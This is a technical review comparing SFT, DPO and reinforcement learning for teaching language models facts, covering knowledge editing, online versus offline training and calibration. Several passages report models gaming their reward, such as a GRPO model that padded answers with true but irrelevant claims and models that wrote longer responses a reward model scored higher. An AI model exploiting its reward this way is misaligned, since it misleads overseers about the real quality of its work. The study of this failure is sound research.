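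Training on exam answer keys carries a milder version of this risk, because the examiner may know things that the model doesn't. A short answer such as "Canberra" gives the model little detail to imitate, but thousands of unfamiliar answers could still teach it to answer confidently whether or not it knows. Neither experiment checked whether the model had learned the facts in its training answers, so it may have learned them even though it became less accurate on other facts.

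Lin and colleagues applied their finding to a general assistant based on Llama-2-70B. For prompts that call for facts, they replaced the human-written SFT answers with the pretrained model's own, and they added DPO pairs chosen for accuracy. The resulting model had a FActScore of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for the usual procedure, and followed instructions about equally well. But the pretrained model scored 53.1% when its prompt included example biographies, so alignment still lowered factual accuracy, though by less than usual. In one case study, the new model's answer about an obscure actress was shorter and less detailed, which suggests that some of the improvement came from saying less.

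Gu and colleagues argue that preference training does more than change which answers a model tends to give. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest.

| Answers sampled | Untrained | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

The researchers reason that if training only made good answers more frequent, the trained and untrained models should converge as the number of samples grows. They take the remaining gap as a sign that training changed the model's internal knowledge, but this conclusion seems too strong. The gap shrank from 23 points to 13, and a model that makes fewer doubtful claims can score higher without knowing more. The untrained model's best of 16 answers also beat the trained model's single answer, so it could already produce most of the accurate text.

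The number of topics mattered more than the number of questions about each. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while training on the same total number of questions, with three for each of 894 topics, gave 65.0%. This suggests that exam data works better when it covers many topics than when it has many questions on a few.

### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Stipulated facts and facts from after pretraining are not already in the model, so training has to add them rather than elicit them. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested whether supervised training can do this, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. They trained models on questions with short answers for up to 30 passes over the data. This was ordinary SFT, so the results serve as a baseline for a preference loss on the same answers.

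One dataset described 25 invented people, with facts such as "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds". Another renamed functions in a popular programming library. The models then answered the trained questions, reworded versions of them, and derived questions that required using the new facts.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, trained questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
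| Reworded questions | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?", before and after | 38%, 45% | 63%, 54% | 57%, 61% |
| "Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem?", before and after | 37%, 30% | 35%, 29% | 34%, 39% |
| Renamed functions, trained questions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Writing code with the new name | 18% | 6% | 6% |

The OpenAI models learned the trained answers almost perfectly but gained at most 7 points on derived questions about the invented people, and some got worse. The two Gemini 1.5 models barely learned the new facts, answering at most 6% of the trained questions about news and invented people correctly.

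The models also applied the answers too widely. A model that had learned the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 gave the same temperature for the same day in a future year. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all five models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The tests are still worth copying, because a trainer who checks only the trained question would miss these failures.

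Replacing an existing fact seems harder than adding one. The three OpenAI models answered 30% to 54% of short clinical cases correctly when tested on real changes to medical guidelines, and accuracy was much lower on the renamed functions. This comparison is rough because the derived questions differ in difficulty.

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference loss to replace a model's existing answer with a new fact. The new fact is the chosen response, and the model's current answer is the rejected one. The method, Knowledge Direct Preference Optimization (KDPO), regenerates that answer after every eight training steps, and training stops when the answer matches the new fact.

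The method also generates the rejected answer one word at a time, with the model predicting each word from the preceding words of the preferred answer. Suppose the trainer wants the model to give Australia's capital as "Melbourne, Victoria", and the model currently answers "Canberra, ACT". The model first predicts "Canberra", then predicts "Victoria" after "Melbourne", so the rejected answer is "Canberra, Victoria". Because "Victoria" is in both answers and is predicted from the same preceding words, its two terms cancel. Training therefore changes only the name of the city and leaves the link between Canberra and the ACT alone. The push toward the preferred word and the push away from the rejected word also apply in the same context at every position, which should limit squeezing.

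Rozner and colleagues made 500 edits in sequence and compared KDPO with SFT on the new answers, training a single layer in both cases. They measured edit success on the trained question and its paraphrases, portability to consequences of the new fact, and locality, which is whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

| Model | Edit success: SFT | KDPO | Portability: SFT | KDPO | Locality: SFT | KDPO |
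|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 46.9% | 73.8% | 25.1% | 35.4% | 7.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 76.2% | 87.7% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.5% | 92.2% | 45.5% | 49.5% | 27.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.8% | 87.4% | 28.4% | 47.1% | 11.4% | 35.2% |

KDPO's most consistent advantage is locality, so the rejected answer and the reference model seem to help limit side effects. Its portability is usually higher than SFT's but never reaches 50%. Llama 3's 47.1% is doubtful because it depends on one dataset where portability was 31.2% after 100 edits and 60.4% after 500. As in *FineTuneBench*, the models repeated new facts much more reliably than they used them. For example, a model trained to name Melbourne as Australia's capital might still tell a visitor to go to Canberra to see the parliament.

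Ordinary DPO was about as good as KDPO after 100 edits but damaged the model more after 500. Llama 2's MMLU accuracy fell from 41.2% to 35.7% with DPO, 38.8% with KDPO and 31.9% with SFT. DPO also sometimes blended the old and new answers. When asked for a hockey player's team, the edited model produced "Olympicus Blue Jackbers" instead of the intended "Columbus Blue Bombers".

*PretrainRL* (2026) moves preference training into pretraining. It uses DPO, with the true answer as the chosen response and sampled wrong answers as the rejected ones, because reinforcement learning would be too inefficient for the amount of knowledge involved. This is close to training on exam items at a very large scale. Preference training this early could plausibly help a model connect a new fact to its consequences, and derived questions like those in *FineTuneBench* would be a good test of this.

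## Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

*PretrainRL* uses DPO because reinforcement learning would take too many resources. Most comparisons change the source of the answers, the scoring method and the loss all at once, which makes it hard to tell what researchers give up by using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The most informative experiments change only one of these three factors and keep the starting model and data the same.

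### DPO and PPO in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. They concluded that this was largely because PPO needs careful tuning. With large batches, normalized reward signals and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming.

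They also showed how DPO can go wrong when the pairs cover few of the possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each and never answers Melbourne, and the only training pair prefers Canberra to Sydney. If the policy gives Canberra a probability of $a$ and Sydney $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if Canberra has a probability of 0.1 and Melbourne 0.9. PPO can't end with those probabilities, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Real models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a weaker version of the difference remains. PPO samples answers from outside the pairs, and its penalty discourages drift towards them, whereas the DPO loss doesn't depend on them. In a simulation with eight prompts and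 eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

An exam item covers only the distractors it lists. An unlisted answer such as Perth is in the same position as Melbourne in this example, which is another reason to add an SFT term on the key.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on the same five preference collections. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with its largest gains in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3). But it scored 0.1 points lower on MMLU, their measure of factual knowledge, and 2.5 points lower on TruthfulQA. One collection accounts for more than half of the TruthfulQA gap. With UltraFeedback, which gave the best results overall, PPO was 2.2 points ahead on TruthfulQA.

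Preference training barely changed factual knowledge, whichever algorithm was used. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, and MMLU accuracy ended between 54.7% and 55.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. These datasets mostly record which chatbot reply people or models rated higher, so they may contain few facts for a model to learn.

### New answers during training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of new answers from the effect of the loss. It compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method now widely used for reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

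All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics problems, software checked the final answers, and each DPO pair matched a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. In offline DPO, the original model wrote every response before training began. In the other DPO runs, the researchers updated the model that wrote the responses at regular intervals of 1 to 100 training steps.

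| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
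| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Updating the writer at every step raised DPO's Math500 score by 5 points. Then replacing DPO with GRPO changed the score by only 0.6 points, well within the error. This is good evidence that new answers matter more than the choice between these two losses. The answers don't have to be completely new, since updating the writer every 100 steps worked just as well for mathematics.

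One explanation is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. If training has already made Sydney a rare answer, more pairs that reject Sydney add little, and new samples might show that the model now says Melbourne. In this experiment, offline DPO at least began with the model's own mistakes, whereas written distractors may never have matched them.

Two of the smaller experiments are relevant to exam items. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one did no better than using one random pair, which is further evidence that additional wrong answers add little. Adding an SFT term to DPO with new answers didn't help either. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the chosen responses losing little probability even without it, so likelihood displacement may be less of a problem when the model writes both responses during training.

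They left multiple-choice questions out of the mathematics data because a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning. Pang and colleagues rewrote such questions as open questions in *FEVO* for much the same reason.

Generating new answers during training doesn't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated much more. *CroCo* attributes online DPO's weaker result to the policy exploiting biases in an external reward model. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for chat requests, and their online runs did far better than offline DPO, so an external reward model can't be the whole explanation. Their model did, however, learn to write longer responses, which the reward model scored higher.

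An answer key is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, though the medical experiment described earlier showed that it is possible.

### Checking an answer and producing one

It is puzzling that reinforcement learning should help at all when its reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling answers from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this intuition into a proof. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and training balances reward against entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. The normalizer cancels as it did for DPO, so for any two answers $a$ and $b$, the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ satisfies

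$$\log\pi_r(a\mid x)-\log\pi_r(b\mid x)=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

If the reward model scores Canberra 2 points above Sydney, the best policy makes Canberra $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as Sydney. This policy's log-probabilities predict people's choices exactly as well as the reward model does. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The proof assumes that both kinds of training reach their optimum.

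In practice, they found a clear gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same SFT checkpoint, preference data and DPO optimizer for both methods. Offline DPO used the recorded pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on those same recorded pairs ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 points across the amounts of preference data they tested.

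Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training helps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved online DPO, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimization easier. Online training also helped when all the preference data came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need varied data.

They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model only has to recognize a good summary, and a simple rule may be enough for that. It can learn such a rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under the rule. Offline DPO has to use the preference pairs to learn the harder task of writing summaries. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size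 as the policy.

If they are right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as producing. They tried two:

- With summaries of only two words, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most.
- With a reward that measured word overlap with a human reference summary (ROUGE-L), it brought no improvement. A checker for this reward has to know the reference text, and a model that knows the text can simply write it. Another pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

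Short factual answers resemble both tasks, because "Canberra" is only one or two tokens and a reward model can't check it without knowing Australia's capital. This suggests that online training adds little when a model learns to give such answers. But two null results with small models on one summarization task are modest evidence. The prediction also reverses if the model has to reason at length before answering, because the reasoning is hard to write but the final answer is easy to check against the answer key.

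Another reason to expect little gain from exam items is that DPO essentially reduces to SFT when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, as Pan and colleagues found. Swamy and colleagues proved an exact version of this result for a linear preference loss. A trainer who wants more than SFT from online training should therefore let the model write the chosen responses too, and use the answer key only to grade them.

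### Precision and helpfulness in long answers

Long factual answers are a different case because the model must choose what to include. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared an offline and an online way to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing such answers. Both began with the same SFT on the model's own most accurate responses to about 3,000 prompts.

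For the offline route, they sampled ten responses to each of about 4,000 other prompts. They used VeriScore, an automatic checker that works like FActScore but uses web search, to measure each response's factual precision, the share of its claims that the search results support. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap was more than 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. This produced 3,700 pairs. Without the length condition, the preferred responses tend to be shorter, because leaving out doubtful claims raises precision, and DPO then teaches the model to write less.

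The online route used GRPO on the same set of prompts, with the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a language model judges the answer better overall than the original model's. The main version sets $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1, so an answer with 9 supported claims out of 12 gets a reward of 0.69, or 0.79 with the bonus. Malformed responses get −1.

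The table gives averages over six benchmarks. Detail is the number of supported claims per answer, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Detail | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
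| SFT, then GRPO on precision and helpfulness | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

DPO and the main GRPO version have almost the same precision, but GRPO's win rate is 16.6 points higher. The DPO pairs reflect only precision, so the closest comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which leads DPO by 1.9 points in precision and 5.7 in win rate. The other 10.9 points of the win-rate gap come from adding helpfulness to GRPO's reward. A trainer could also use helpfulness to choose DPO pairs, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

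Even the closer comparison is inexact. The precision term divides by $T+1$, so one correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty correct claims score 0.98. GRPO's reward therefore somewhat favors adding detail, while the DPO pairs have similar lengths by design.

The model in the last row clearly exploited its reward. It has the best precision and detail but the lowest win rate, because it added true but irrelevant statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. One advantage of training on short exam answers such as "Canberra", rather than on essays, is that they leave no room for irrelevant statements.

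Online training also needed more hardware. DPO ran on 16 H100 processors, while GRPO used 40 and the checker used another 32. Chen and colleagues first had to cut VeriScore's time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. With four responses per prompt and one pass through the data, GRPO needed only about 16,000 checks, compared with about 40,000 to build the DPO pairs, but online training has to wait for each result.

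### Accuracy and confidence on exam questions

In the comparison closest to training on exam items, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ordinary SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data for 1,600 steps each. Their seven tasks include CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, where the model outputs the letter of an option, and TriviaQA, where it writes a short answer. For the tasks with fixed labels, the rejected response in each DPO pair was a random wrong label.

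They also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. For a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total for all the letters. For a free-form answer, it is the corresponding share for "Yes" when the model judges whether its answer is correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so answers given with 70% confidence add no error if 70% of them are correct. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

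| Training | Accuracy, all tasks | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | TriviaQA without documents | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% | 79.6% | 54.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 83.5% | 91.3% | 52.5% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 81.8% | 89.4% | 53.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 80.2% | 85.4% | 54.4% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

SFT was the most accurate method on both multiple-choice tasks, and reinforcement learning was the least accurate. This is evidence that a trainer with an answer key doesn't need reinforcement learning to improve a model's choices. It also fits the medical experiment, where SFT and reinforcement learning on multiple-choice data gave similar multiple-choice scores. SFT's margin over DPO is less certain, because DPO trained on half as many questions per step and used half the learning rate. TriviaQA scores hardly changed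 under any method. Its DPO pairs used an empty response as the rejected answer, so they provide little evidence about training against real wrong answers.

Xie and colleagues write that DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. This is true compared with SFT, but both methods had a lower calibration error than the starting model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Only DPO's AUROC fell below the starting level. The researchers attribute the lower errors mainly to higher accuracy, since a model that is always nearly certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often.

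A small example shows why the losses differ. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the two-option questions in a group, and A is the correct answer to 70% of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when A has a probability of 0.7, which is calibrated. Always choosing A earns the most reward, so reinforcement learning pushes its probability towards 1. For DPO, the formula given earlier for the optimum makes the ratio of A's probability to B's $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$ if the reference model gives both options equal probability. With $\beta$ at 1, A gets a probability of 0.7, but with the 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used, A becomes about 23 million times as likely as B.

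The trained models show the same pattern. Xie and colleagues sorted the CommonsenseQA questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In the third-lowest group, the DPO model was right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 1.000, while the SFT model was right 68% of the time with a confidence of 0.739.

Near-certainty does no harm if the trainer only wants the model to repeat stipulated facts. It matters more for real facts, where confidence can determine when the model looks something up. After SFT, the model could retrieve documents for 58% of TriviaQA questions and still get 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving them every time. The original model's confidence was so close to 0 or 1 that raising the threshold for a lookup from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with retrieval from 25% to 31%.

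### Current training recipes

Reinforcement learning is now the usual final training stage for reasoning models. Chen and colleagues call online methods such as GRPO the de facto standard, and Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model trained with GRPO at large scale. Mathematics and programming suit this approach because software can easily check an answer, however long the reasoning that led to it.

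Preference losses are still used where generating new attempts is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to carry out research tasks, using SFT followed by offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of complete attempts, which a language model scored for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. The paper avoids online reinforcement learning, citing its cost. An exam question is much cheaper to attempt than a research task, so that argument is weaker for multiple-choice data.

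DPO keeps some of its efficiency advantage even when the model generates new answers during training. Lanchantin and colleagues note that it processes only two responses per prompt at each step, whereas GRPO processes a whole group. But in their experiments, DPO training often diverged suddenly, and they had to adjust the optimizer to make this less common.

Trainers can also combine the methods. Chen and colleagues put SFT before both DPO and GRPO. Without it, their DPO models struggled to follow the required reasoning format, and GRPO was less stable. Swamy and colleagues improved an offline DPO model with a round of online DPO, without collecting any new human preferences. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues recommend the opposite order, with a short round of SFT afterwards that uses the model's own correct responses as targets for reasoning and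 free-answer tasks. Training on the original solutions from a set of grade-school maths problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Single-word exam keys have no reasoning style to conflict with the model's own, but this result is a reason not to add someone else's explanations to them.
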